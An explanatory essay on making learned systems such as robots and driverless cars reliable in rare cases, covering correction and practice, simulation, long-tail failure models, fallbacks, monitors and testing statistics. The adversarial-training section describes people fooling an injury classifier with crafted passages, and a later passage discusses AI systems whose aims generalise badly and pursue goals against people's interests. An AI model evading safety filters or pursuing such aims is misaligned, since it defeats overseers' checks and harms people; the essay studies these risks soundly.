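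*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applied this approach to five tasks. Policies that had only copied demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. Corrections raised the average to 81.0%, and the robots' subsequent practice without further corrections raised it to 97.3%. The researchers tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had not supplied any training data.

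| Task | Robots used for practice | Failures before practice | Failures after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 17 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone in place | 16 | 48 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 25 of 120 | 2 of 120 |

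The flower result is not evidence of improvement, but failure rates on the other four tasks fell by too much to be luck. Even so, two failures in 120 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%.

With corrections alone, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on the stool task as the fleet grew. This may be because people can only watch and correct a limited number of robots, or because people find the tasks difficult too. Six people who operated the robots by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time, the same as the policies trained on corrections. The match may be a coincidence, but there is little reason to expect a policy that copies people to become much more reliable than they are.

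During practice, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When an attempt failed, a program took a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end. It then searched the successful attempts for the stretches that most resembled the clip in camera images and joint positions, allowing for differences in speed. The policy trained more often on the best matches, typically ten, so that it copied successful actions from situations like those that came before its failures.

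*Learning from Fleet Experience* found the matching step essential in a test on the phone box with 16 robots. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Practice raised this to 86.7% with matching, but lowered it to 64.2% when training used randomly chosen successful attempts. With only eight robots, practice produced too little data and made the policies for the stool and the phone box worse.

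#### Removing one failure mode

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with practice in a different way. They trained a second network to predict how long the robot still needed to finish its task, then labelled each action "good" or "bad" depending on whether it led to enough progress compared with this prediction. The policy learned from both kinds of action, with their labels, and when deployed it received the "good" label as an instruction. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on two hard tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso.

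They also tried to remove a single failure mode from a policy that folded T-shirts, which often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts, with no corrections, the policy folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. But every attempt began with the shirt in a position from which the old policy often failed. In ordinary use, a rare failure might take many thousands of attempts to appear as many times.

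Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections alone to fix every problem, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, and operators are inconsistent and cannot easily teach subtle improvements such as greater speed. *ROVE* (2026) adds that humanoid robots are so hard to control that people's corrections are often poor, and policies that copy those corrections can learn hesitation and mistakes.

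*BEE* (2026) deals with this by predicting how a person would correct each action and how consistent those corrections are in each direction of movement. For example, people guiding a plug into a socket might agree closely on its sideways position but not on its height during the approach. The policy stays close to the human correction where people agree and learns by trial and error where they differ. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives.

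Corrections can still fix common failures efficiently. In *DexHiL* (2026), a robot hand learned to pull a tissue from a box. After three rounds of corrections, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for a policy trained only on data collected in advance.

#### Checking that a repair caused the improvement

A rising success rate during training does not prove that the training worked. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a statement by the robot manufacturer Humanoid, describes a run in which the average reward, roughly the success rate, rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But the company also ran the old policy in about 10% of attempts, and that policy's reward rose just as much, because something in the surroundings had made the task easier.

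Humanoid now measures every gain against an old policy running at the same time. By this measure, the company reports, practice on real robots raised success from 80% to 98% at handing items to a person and from 78% to 99% at lifting a container. Its target is 99.9%, which would require a further tenfold cut in failures even at lifting a container, the better of the two tasks.

### Replaying a log and simulating reactions

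Developers also use simulation to look for failures. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with a new policy controlling the car. The other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the tested car does.

Replay can create failures that would not happen in reality. If the new policy slows for a pedestrian whom the original driver passed, the recorded van behind it keeps going and hits the tested car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide failures. If a recorded driver braked to let the original car merge, the simulated driver will brake again even when the new policy merges too late or too aggressively.

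In a reactive simulation, other road users respond to the tested car. Waymo considers this essential for training by trial and error, because the policy learns from the consequences of its actions. However, the results depend on how realistic the simulated reactions are. A policy trained among unrealistically patient drivers might learn to cut in front of other cars.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates the camera images and lidar (laser-scanner) readings that a car would receive in an imagined scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It can therefore generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

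Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe a scene in words, including the weather and time of day. The World Model fills in parts of the street that the cameras never recorded. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded street lack those parts, so they break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

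In its announcement, Waymo does not say how closely the generated scenes match reality or how much they reduce failures on the road. Realism is hardest to check for the rarest events, because there are few recordings to compare with the simulation. The generated scenes also don't show how often an event occurs, so a failure rate measured on them is not the rate for real driving.

### Reinforcement learning on difficult driving scenes

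Recordings of human drivers contain few dangerous situations, so a policy that only imitates them gets little guidance there. A simulator can penalise a collision in any situation, including ones that no human driver has demonstrated. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding or penalising the results of its actions. Training maximised

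(expected total reward) + λ × (average log-probability of the human drivers' actions),

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward was a simple penalty that began when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. Imitation taught everything else about how to drive.

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely an existing driving system was to crash or nearly crash in each segment. They used this estimate as a difficulty score and trained all the policies on the hardest 10% of segments. The next table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, averaged over three training runs.

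| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying each recorded action | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the best method that used imitation alone. Across all segments it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The combined method covered 88% of the distance the human drivers covered, compared with 97% for imitation in the simulator, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously.

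The simulator replayed other road users from logs, so they could not react to the car. This probably made the combined method look worse than it was. In a sample of 40 of its failures, 15 happened because the car left the recorded route and a replayed vehicle hit it, compared with six of 40 for imitation in the simulator. Lu and colleagues recommended adding road users that react. By 2025 Waymo was using a reactive simulator for reinforcement learning, and its critic helped provide the rewards.

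### Searching for failures on purpose

Adversarial training uses an adversary, a person or a program, to find inputs on which a system fails, and then trains the system on them. It can find failures that would take years to appear in ordinary use. The safety curricula for walking robots apply a similar idea to terrain.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested this approach on text. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they aimed to develop methods for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that continued stories, and treated any sentence that introduced an injury as a catastrophe. The model received three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe or imply an injury, and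 rejected it if the score exceeded a threshold.

The threshold could be very strict because the story model could generate another sentence after a rejection. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold as far as they could without human readers judging the stories noticeably worse. The final classifier rejected any sentence that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

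The adversarial training had three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. A language model then paraphrased them. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. In each round, new examples replaced some of the training data, so the total number stayed the same.

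| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages that the classifier missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages that it rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without any filter, 2.4% of the passages in the ordinary test set were injurious. The classifier let through two in 100,033, or 0.002%, but it did equally well before adversarial training, so the low failure rate came from the strict threshold. Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find on purpose but had no measurable effect on ordinary text. The test was too small to show a modest effect, since halving the miss rate would have meant one fewer miss.

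The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes, one researcher constructed a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style instead of injuries.

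It listed several choices in the training as causes. Contractors had to make the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases instead of blatant ones. The classifier was small, and the team rarely updated it during the search, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Because of these mistakes, the project showed only that adversarial training does not work easily, not that it cannot work.

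Later work on robots supports retraining more often, up to a point. *Learning from Fleet Experience* varied how often the robots received an updated policy. Success on the phone box was 80.0% with updates every 1,500 training steps, 86.7% with updates every 500, and 75.0% with updates every 100. Very frequent updates may leave too little time to collect experience with each version.

Developers have also begun to automate the search. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. By 2026, language models were doing similar work in other fields. Palghat Parameswaran and colleagues built a terrain generator that used one to design new obstacles from records of a robot's failures, and Mobileye uses automated reasoning to propose causes of failures and look for further examples. Both methods start from failures that have already occurred, so they may still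 miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

### The cost of oversampling rare cases

Every method above shows the system rare cases more often than they occur in use. One cost is that the system learns the wrong frequencies. Suppose a doubtful object on the road is really a person with probability p, and the training data contain k times too many people. A classifier that learns these data perfectly will estimate the probability as

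kp / (kp + 1 − p).

For p = 1% and k = 20, the estimate is about 17%. A car that relied on it would brake for many harmless objects. Engineers who know k can correct the estimate by dividing the odds by k, if the extra examples resemble real ones. They can instead set the threshold by experiment. Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious passages up to five times in their training data, but this did not matter much because they chose the threshold by testing its effect on story quality.

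A driving policy is harder to correct afterwards because it produces actions, not probabilities. Lu and colleagues trained their policies on three sets of segments and found that concentrating on difficult segments had both benefits and drawbacks.

| | Trained on all segments | Trained on the hardest 10% | Trained on the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions: failures on all segments | 4.35% | 3.64% | 6.85% |
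| Copying recorded actions: failures on the hardest 1% | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning: failures on all segments | 3.35% | 2.81% | 3.38% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning: failures on the hardest 1% | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning: distance covered, relative to human drivers | 95% | 88% | 75% |

Training on the hardest 10% reduced failures on both difficult and ordinary segments. Training on only the hardest 1% made both methods worse, even on the hardest segments. A lack of data may be part of the reason, since that set contained only 40,000 segments, compared with 400,000 in the hardest 10% and 6.4 million in the full set. The combined method also covered less distance as its training became more difficult, although at the hardest setting the distance varied widely between training runs.

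A small increase in failures on common cases can cancel a large improvement on rare ones. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up 1% of use, and retraining cuts its failure rate from 10% to 5%, which lowers the overall failure rate by 0.05 percentage points. If the retraining also raises the failure rate on common cases from 0.10% to 0.15%, it cancels almost all of that gain. The retraining may still be worthwhile if the rare failures are more dangerous, but developers need a large test of common cases to detect the increase in common failures.

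Developers can limit the damage by keeping common cases in the training mix, as the safety curriculum for ANYmal did. Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original general-purpose model, using all the data collected so far for the task, because repeatedly retraining the latest version could make it drift. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) left the main network unchanged and adjusted its actions only in situations close to those that a person had corrected. With a few short corrections, the robot arm succeeded in 80% of the cases it had previously failed and did as well as before on those it could already handle. This method works best for near misses, which a small change of movement can fix, and helps less when the robot has misunderstood the whole situation.

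## Whether repair can reach the threshold, and what covers the remainder

Finding failures and training on them lowers the failure rate, but perhaps not enough. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that when most of a system's value lies in its rare cases, fixing problems as they appear will never capture that value.

### Wentworth's argument

In *Value of the Long Tail*, Wentworth guesses that a car needing human intervention on one trip in 100 would have less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving one, and perhaps less than 1%. He had seen the same problem at a mortgage company that wanted to approve loans automatically. About 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, were easy to automate. But most loans had something odd, such as income from alimony, a roof repair in progress or an ex-spouse on the title, and any one of these meant a person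 had to handle the loan. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of being routine, a loan with ten conditions has only a 35% chance of being entirely routine.

A second post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, is about whether repair can solve the problem. Its example is a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims of around N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months, so a claim of around $5 million comes about once a year and one of around $25 million about once a decade. Wentworth concludes that the insurer's expected profit is negative infinity, because the rarest fires are so large. The insurer then starts learning from each big fire how to prevent similar ones. After some decades it has prevented 95% of fires, but its expected profit is still negative infinity, because the largest fires have different causes and have not happened yet.

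The infinite loss requires a heavier tail than these figures suggest. If claims of at least N million dollars arrive once every N^1.5 months, starting from $1 million, claims average $3 million a month, and the insurer would lose a finite amount. The average becomes infinite only if claims of at least N million dollars arrive once every N months or more often.

Wentworth's argument about cars applies even if losses are finite. He expects that once engineers have fixed the simple problems, the remaining failures will come from interactions among about six subsystems. With 100 subsystems, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places such problems could occur. (Counting each set of six different subsystems once gives about 1.2 billion.) If 30% of problems are like this, engineers could spend millions of hours on repairs with little effect. He concludes that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative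 feedback and improvement."

### How far repair lowers the failure rate

A simple model can test this conclusion. Suppose a system has N failure modes. Mode i causes failures at random at an average rate λ_i, and engineers repair it as soon as it causes one. The chance that mode i has caused no failure after exposure t is e^(−λ_i·t), so the expected remaining failure rate is

R(t) = Σ λ_i · e^(−λ_i·t).

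In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found an upper limit for this sum. Engineers have probably already repaired a mode with a high rate, and a mode with a very low rate adds little even if it remains. The modes that add most are those with a rate of 1/t, and each of them adds 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. Therefore

R(t) ≤ N/(e·t).

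If a driverless fleet started with 1,000 failure modes, its expected failure rate after 200 million miles would be at most one per 544,000 miles. To guarantee an expected rate of at most one per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 37 billion miles.

If N is in the billions, as Wentworth supposes, the limit guarantees little. The result then depends on how the rates are distributed. If they follow a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−β), over infinitely many modes, R(t) falls as t^(−(β−1)/β), just as the share of unseen cases falls with more training data. R(t) keeps falling, but each additional nine of reliability multiplies the exposure needed.

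Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derive a faster fall in the failure rate for large software products. In their model, the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over powers of ten, so as many faults cause a failure every 1,000 to 10,000 hours as every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. The remaining failure rate is k/t for some constant k, and each further nine takes about 2.3k repairs.

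| Spread of failure rates | R(t) falls as | Growth in exposure per nine | Growth in repairs per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over powers of ten | t^(−1) | 10 times | None: each nine takes the same number |
| Power law, β = 2 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times | 10 times |
| Power law, β = 1.25 | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

With an even spread, each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, if work means the number of repairs. But each nine still requires ten times as much exposure as the last. A company could therefore add nines at a steady pace if its fleet grew tenfold during the work on each one, but would slow down if its fleet stayed the same size.

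Wentworth's example is worse than any row of the table. If 30% of failures come from a billion equally rare modes, repairing every other mode removes only 70% of failures, which adds about half a nine of reliability. Repairing a few thousand of the billion as well would remove almost none of the remaining failures.

#### Which spread is realistic

Ordinary software seems closer to the top of the table. Brady and colleagues cite a study by Adams of faults in commercial software, in which the more common faults fit a power law with β = 2 and the rarer ones fit the even spread. Fuzzing, which tests programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, gives similar results. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), earlier experiments found that the amount of code reached grows roughly with the logarithm of testing time, and that the number of bugs found grows in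 proportion to the code reached. Together, these findings imply that each tenfold increase in testing time yields about the same number of new bugs.

In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research suggesting that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve. If so, few faults would have very low rates, and repair would eventually lower the failure rate faster than in any row of the table.

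Machines seem to improve more slowly. Engineers often assume that the number of failures during testing grows as t^b. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* explains that when they repair every failure mode the first time it occurs, the number of modes discovered follows the same curve. Typical values of b are 0.4 to 0.8, which correspond to β between 2.5 and 1.25.

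Public evidence about driverless cars is weaker. Companies testing in California report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis that found some manufacturers' reliability improving by this measure. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. Human supervisors sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to take over when they should.

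### Repairs that fix several faults, and repairs that add new ones

The model assumes that each repair removes one mode and changes nothing else, but retraining a learned system can remove several modes at once. If m equally rare modes share a cause, the first failure from any of them leads engineers to repair them all, so the remaining rate becomes R(m·t). With m = 10, this gains half a nine at β = 2 and a fifth of a nine at β = 1.25. The gain happens only once, and each further nine still multiplies the required exposure by the same factor. That factor falls only if repairs cover larger and larger groups of modes, which would require the system to generalise better as it improves.

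If engineers need to see d failures from a mode before they can repair it, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes d times as high.

Repairs can also introduce faults. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a new fault is subject to the same limit as an old one, counted from the moment it appears, so an occasional bad repair matters little in the long run. In their data on a set of programs with 31 known faults, a faulty correction caused one failure to come far sooner than the limit predicted, but this hardly affected later reliability. Brady and colleagues mention a variant in which each repair removes only 0.85 of a fault on balance, which would increase the total number of repairs by about 18%.

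A steady supply of new faults is more serious. Even if engineers repair every fault after its first failure, each fault that is discovered this way has caused one failure, so the failure rate settles near the rate at which such faults arrive. If updates to a driverless fleet introduced ten of them per million miles, the fleet would end up with about ten failures per million miles. Learned systems are particularly at risk because retraining can change the network's behaviour in many situations at once.

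A change in use can have a similar effect. Bishop and Bloomfield expect reliability to drop whenever a system first enters a part of its input distribution, and then to recover. In records of telephone switching equipment, failures became more frequent again after long use, apparently because new sites used the equipment differently. A robotaxi company that enters a new city can expect the same. Brady and colleagues describe a smaller version from their own work. Once one team of testers was finding few new bugs, a second team would quickly find important ones.

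### Objections to Wentworth's argument

Readers of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* pointed out that an insurer's liability is limited, and that a power law that fits past claims may not hold for much larger ones. Wentworth replied that he wrote the second half of the post for this reason, and that in practice the problem is usually the combined frequency of many unrelated failures, each with limited consequences. He made an exception for threats to human survival, where the problem is the size of a single event.

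Another reader argued that a huge number of possible failures does not make them likely. The reader said that a car that is safe on 99% of trips fails by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one, rather than by having six subsystems go wrong together. Someone in the thread replied that this suggested how immature the cars of the time were. If one such error can cause an accident, engineers have not yet reached the long tail. People have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when they misidentify the thing.

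According to a later comment in the thread, people basically never make complex software highly reliable by starting with buggy code and fixing problems until no more appear; they use methods such as formal specifications, proofs of correctness and tests designed to break the system. Shah replied that the large technology companies do write buggy software and fix problems as they come up, and have captured a lot of economic value without solving every problem. Wentworth agreed that their software is full of bugs, but concluded from this that it does not need to be highly reliable. He wrote that if even one in 100 of those bugs had killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business.

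Repair also requires an organisation to survive the first failure, and a mode that causes only one failure in the repair model can still destroy the organisation. Knight Capital was the largest high-frequency trader in American shares until 1 August 2012, when someone accidentally connected the real market to a program that generated random test orders. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but the company did not survive the losses.

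Shah's main reply was that thresholds are finite and differ between fields, so testing and repair can reach them in some fields. The model supports this. Suppose a system fails once in 100 trips and the threshold is one failure in a million. Reaching it takes 10,000 times the exposure if failure rates are evenly spread, 100 million times at β = 2, and 10^20 times at β = 1.25. Wentworth's "cannot" is too strong if failure rates are evenly spread, because a product that grows from a thousand users to ten million gets 10,000 times the exposure through ordinary use. At β = 1.25 he is right in practice, unless repairs generalise.

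#### Rare mistakes and wrong aims

Shah also thinks a system that generalises well may handle rare cases without a repair for each one. This matters for a disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI. He accepts that rare "dumb mistakes" by AI systems are likely and may cost lives, but he is more hopeful about preventing one from competently pursuing an aim that conflicts with people's interests.

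He argues that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by accident, so the danger comes from systems that are trying to cause one. Such a system would have to generalise very well, because it could not learn from a previous catastrophe. But a system that generalises that well should also handle rare cases well, or at least learn from them as they occur.

Shah himself raised the counterargument that a system's capabilities might generalise well while its aims generalise badly. He finds this plausible but less compelling, because people can often grasp a new task from an explanation and make few mistakes, or at least know when the risk of error is too high. A capable AI system would presumably have the same general knowledge and reasoning.

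Wentworth thinks the counterargument is roughly right. He imagines a system with unlimited data and computing power that predicts the world as well as possible. Someone still has to translate what people want into an aim for the system, and that translation can itself go wrong in a long tail of cases. An instruction such as "work out what I mean and do that" would help, but if its original wording is inadequate, there may be no way to correct it later.

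Wentworth and Shah disagree less than this suggests. Wentworth sees at least a 20% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be aligned by default. Shah accepts the argument as a reason not to be confident of this, but not as a prediction that things will go badly. The repair model cannot settle the question because it assumes that failures happen at random and that people can repair the system after the first one.

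### Restricting the operational domain

The simplest alternative to teaching a system every rare case is to keep it away from some of them. Suppose 2% of a car's miles are in snow, and 60% of its failures happen there. If the car never drives in snow, it drives 2% fewer miles, and its failure rate on the remaining miles falls by 59%.

Excluding difficult conditions from service works when a few recognisable ones cause a large share of failures. It does little about unrelated failures scattered across every street. The operator also has to know about the condition before the trip begins. A company can exclude a mountain road permanently, but a storm or a new construction zone can appear during a trip.

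Waymo maps its service areas in detail beforehand, which it says lets the car's computer focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Each expansion of the area brings unfamiliar cases, and the company can limit the failures they cause by starting with few cars.

### Declining uncertain cases

A system can also abstain, which means passing a case it is unsure about to a person or another system. Usually, the system estimates its chance of being wrong and abstains when the estimate exceeds a limit. A lower limit prevents more errors but leaves more cases unanswered. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as passing the case on, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%.

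The result depends on how well the system can tell difficult cases from easy ones. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 requests are ordinary, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 50 are unusual, with an error rate of 20%. Suppose also that the system recognises 90% of the unusual requests and mistakes 2% of the ordinary ones for unusual.

| | Answers everything | Declines requests that seem unusual |
|---|---|---|
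| Requests answered | 1,000 | 936 |
| Errors | 10.95 | 1.93 |
| Errors per request answered | 1.1% | 0.21% |

Declining 6.4% of requests removes more than four-fifths of the errors. But the five requests that the system fails to recognise as unusual cause over half of the remaining errors. Reducing errors much further requires the system to recognise unusual cases better, and it has had little training in recognising the rarest ones.

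Reaching a very low error rate can require rejecting many harmless cases. Ziegler and colleagues could accept a story filter that rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, because the story model then wrote another sentence. A search tool that refused a quarter of its users' questions would lose many of those users.

When only a few cases need a person and handing them over takes little effort, partial automation can be very valuable, and its value grows steadily as the system handles more cases. Wentworth's argument applies when the person has to be present all the time or redo most of the work.

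### Checking actions before the system takes them

A separate program can check each action a system proposes and block the dangerous ones. Waymo describes an onboard layer that checks every path its driving system proposes and rejects any that would break physical limits or traffic laws, or risk a collision. Such a check can be easier to get right than the driving because it only has to recognise bad paths rather than find a good one.

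A check helps less if it fails in the same situations as the system it supervises. If a driving system proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 trips, and the check independently misses one dangerous path in 100, the car will take a dangerous path on about one trip in a million. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths come from something that neither can detect, such as a person hidden from every sensor, that rises to about 11 trips in a million. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but the layer also uses AI, and the company does not report how often it makes the same mistake as the system it checks.

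Other monitors check the system's behaviour for signs of trouble. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two for robot arms, neither of which needs examples of past failures. One looks for erratic behaviour by checking whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other. The other uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task.

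### Fallback controllers

A language model can decline a request, but a car on a busy road or a robot halfway up a staircase has to do something. Such a system needs a fallback controller, which is simpler or more cautious than the usual one and takes over when the usual one is unreliable. A robotaxi's fallback might be to pull over.

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fallback for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a single depth camera. The camera lets the robot prepare for gaps and high platforms, but glare, reflections or an object over the lens can mislead the robot and make it fall. In the fallback, the robot ignores the camera and walks using measurements of its joints and body movement.

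As with ANYmal, a student policy learned to copy a teacher that had an accurate map of the simulated ground. On ordinary terrain, the teacher had no map in 40% of training runs, so it learned to walk both with and without one. The student used camera images, which were sometimes corrupted for 0.1 to 5 seconds during training. During these periods, the student had to copy what the teacher did without the map.

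The student also has a "gate", a small network that estimates whether the images are reliable. When its score falls below 0.5, the gate blocks all visual information. It lets the information through again only when the score reaches 0.8, which stops it from switching rapidly back and forth.

Wang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions under severe image corruption in simulation. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100.

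| Terrain | No practice without sight | Practice without sight, but no gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Up stairs | 0 | 73 | 95 |
| Down stairs | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Most of the improvement came from practising the fallback. Without that practice the robot never succeeded, so cutting off the camera alone would not have been enough. The gate and the related uncertainty estimate then reduced failures from 77 in 500 runs to 6.

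#### When the gate fails to notice

The gate missed the corruption in 3.1% of time steps when it was a kind used in training, but in 24% when it was one of two kinds not used in training, stripes and oval reflections. It wrongly closed in only 0.4% of time steps with clear images.

The effect of missed detections is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of cases in which the usual controller is unreliable, m the share of those that the gate misses, and f_usual and f_fallback the failure rates of the two controllers in them. These cases then contribute

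h × [m × f_usual + (1 − m) × f_fallback]

to the overall failure rate. Suppose h is 1%, and the usual controller fails in half of these cases and the fallback in 1%. Without a fallback, the contribution is 0.5%. If the gate misses 3% of cases, it drops to about 0.025%, a twentyfold improvement. If the gate misses 24%, it drops only to about 0.13%, a fourfold improvement, even though the fallback itself is just as good. The measured miss rates may make the gate look worse than it is in practice, because the robot acts 50 times a second and the gate can catch a problem a moment after missing it.

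Wang and colleagues also tested the real robot with six kinds of image corruption, trying each kind five times at each of three speeds, both on flat ground and on stairs. The robot succeeded in all 90 trials on flat ground and in 83 of 90 on stairs. One of the three speeds was zero, so in a third of the trials the robot only had to stand. Five of the seven failures involved motion blur, which was not among the severe corruptions used in training. At the highest speed on stairs, the robot succeeded in two of five trials with motion blur.

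The fallback of walking by feel works only on ordinary terrain, because a robot that has to jump a gap needs to see the far edge. Developers can reduce the risk of the robot losing its vision during a jump by allowing jumps only when the images have been clear for some time, but if it does lose its vision in mid-air, it has no safe alternative.

### Remote help

A system that can stop safely can also wait for a person to advise it. Waymo reports having about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road and every assistant were always busy, each car could receive at most an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. The practical limit is lower, because requests arrive unevenly and a car waiting for a free assistant may block traffic.

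*Value of the Long Tail* gives two reasons why such help can fail. A person may not have time to respond, as when a car is about to crash. They may also need to understand the whole situation before dealing with any part of it, as with a complicated mortgage, so automating the rest saves little work. One reader of the post adds that people who rarely have to step in may lose the practice they need to do it well.

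Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped at a confusing roadblock, where an assistant can look at the camera images and suggest a way round. It can't help with a child who runs into the road, which the car has to handle by itself. It also can't help when the car fails to detect a problem, because the car then sends no request for help.

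## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Safeguards such as fallbacks and remote help can bring a system's failure rate below the required threshold, but someone still has to show that they have. The most direct way is to run the system in ordinary use and count its failures, which takes longer when failures are rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

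(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.3%. Supporting a claim of 99.99% reliability (four nines) takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and 99.999% (five nines) takes about 300,000.

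The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. A developer who needs a limit of 3/n and sees one failure in n trials must therefore run 58% more trials without another failure.

The rule assumes that the trials match the intended use and that failures are independent. Failures with a shared cause violate the second assumption. The "95%" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew before the test.

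### Miles needed to compare cars with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes far longer. Let λ be the human death rate per mile, and suppose the fleet's true rate is 20% lower. Over n miles, the fleet should cause 0.2λn fewer deaths than human drivers would. To be convincing at 95% confidence, this gap has to be at least 1.645 times the standard deviation of the fleet's own count:

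0.2λn ≥ 1.645 × √(0.8λn).

Solving this gives λn ≥ 54, so the fleet must cover the distance over which human drivers would cause 54 deaths. That is about 5 billion miles, 18 times as far as in the first test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the same distance from the RAND study and note that about 43 people would die during the test.

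Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass only about half the time, because its count could come out a little high by chance. Raising that chance of passing to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

These distances look more attainable than they once did. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now gives ten times as many rides a week. Its total distance driven rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 (quoted in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026) to 271.3 million six months later.

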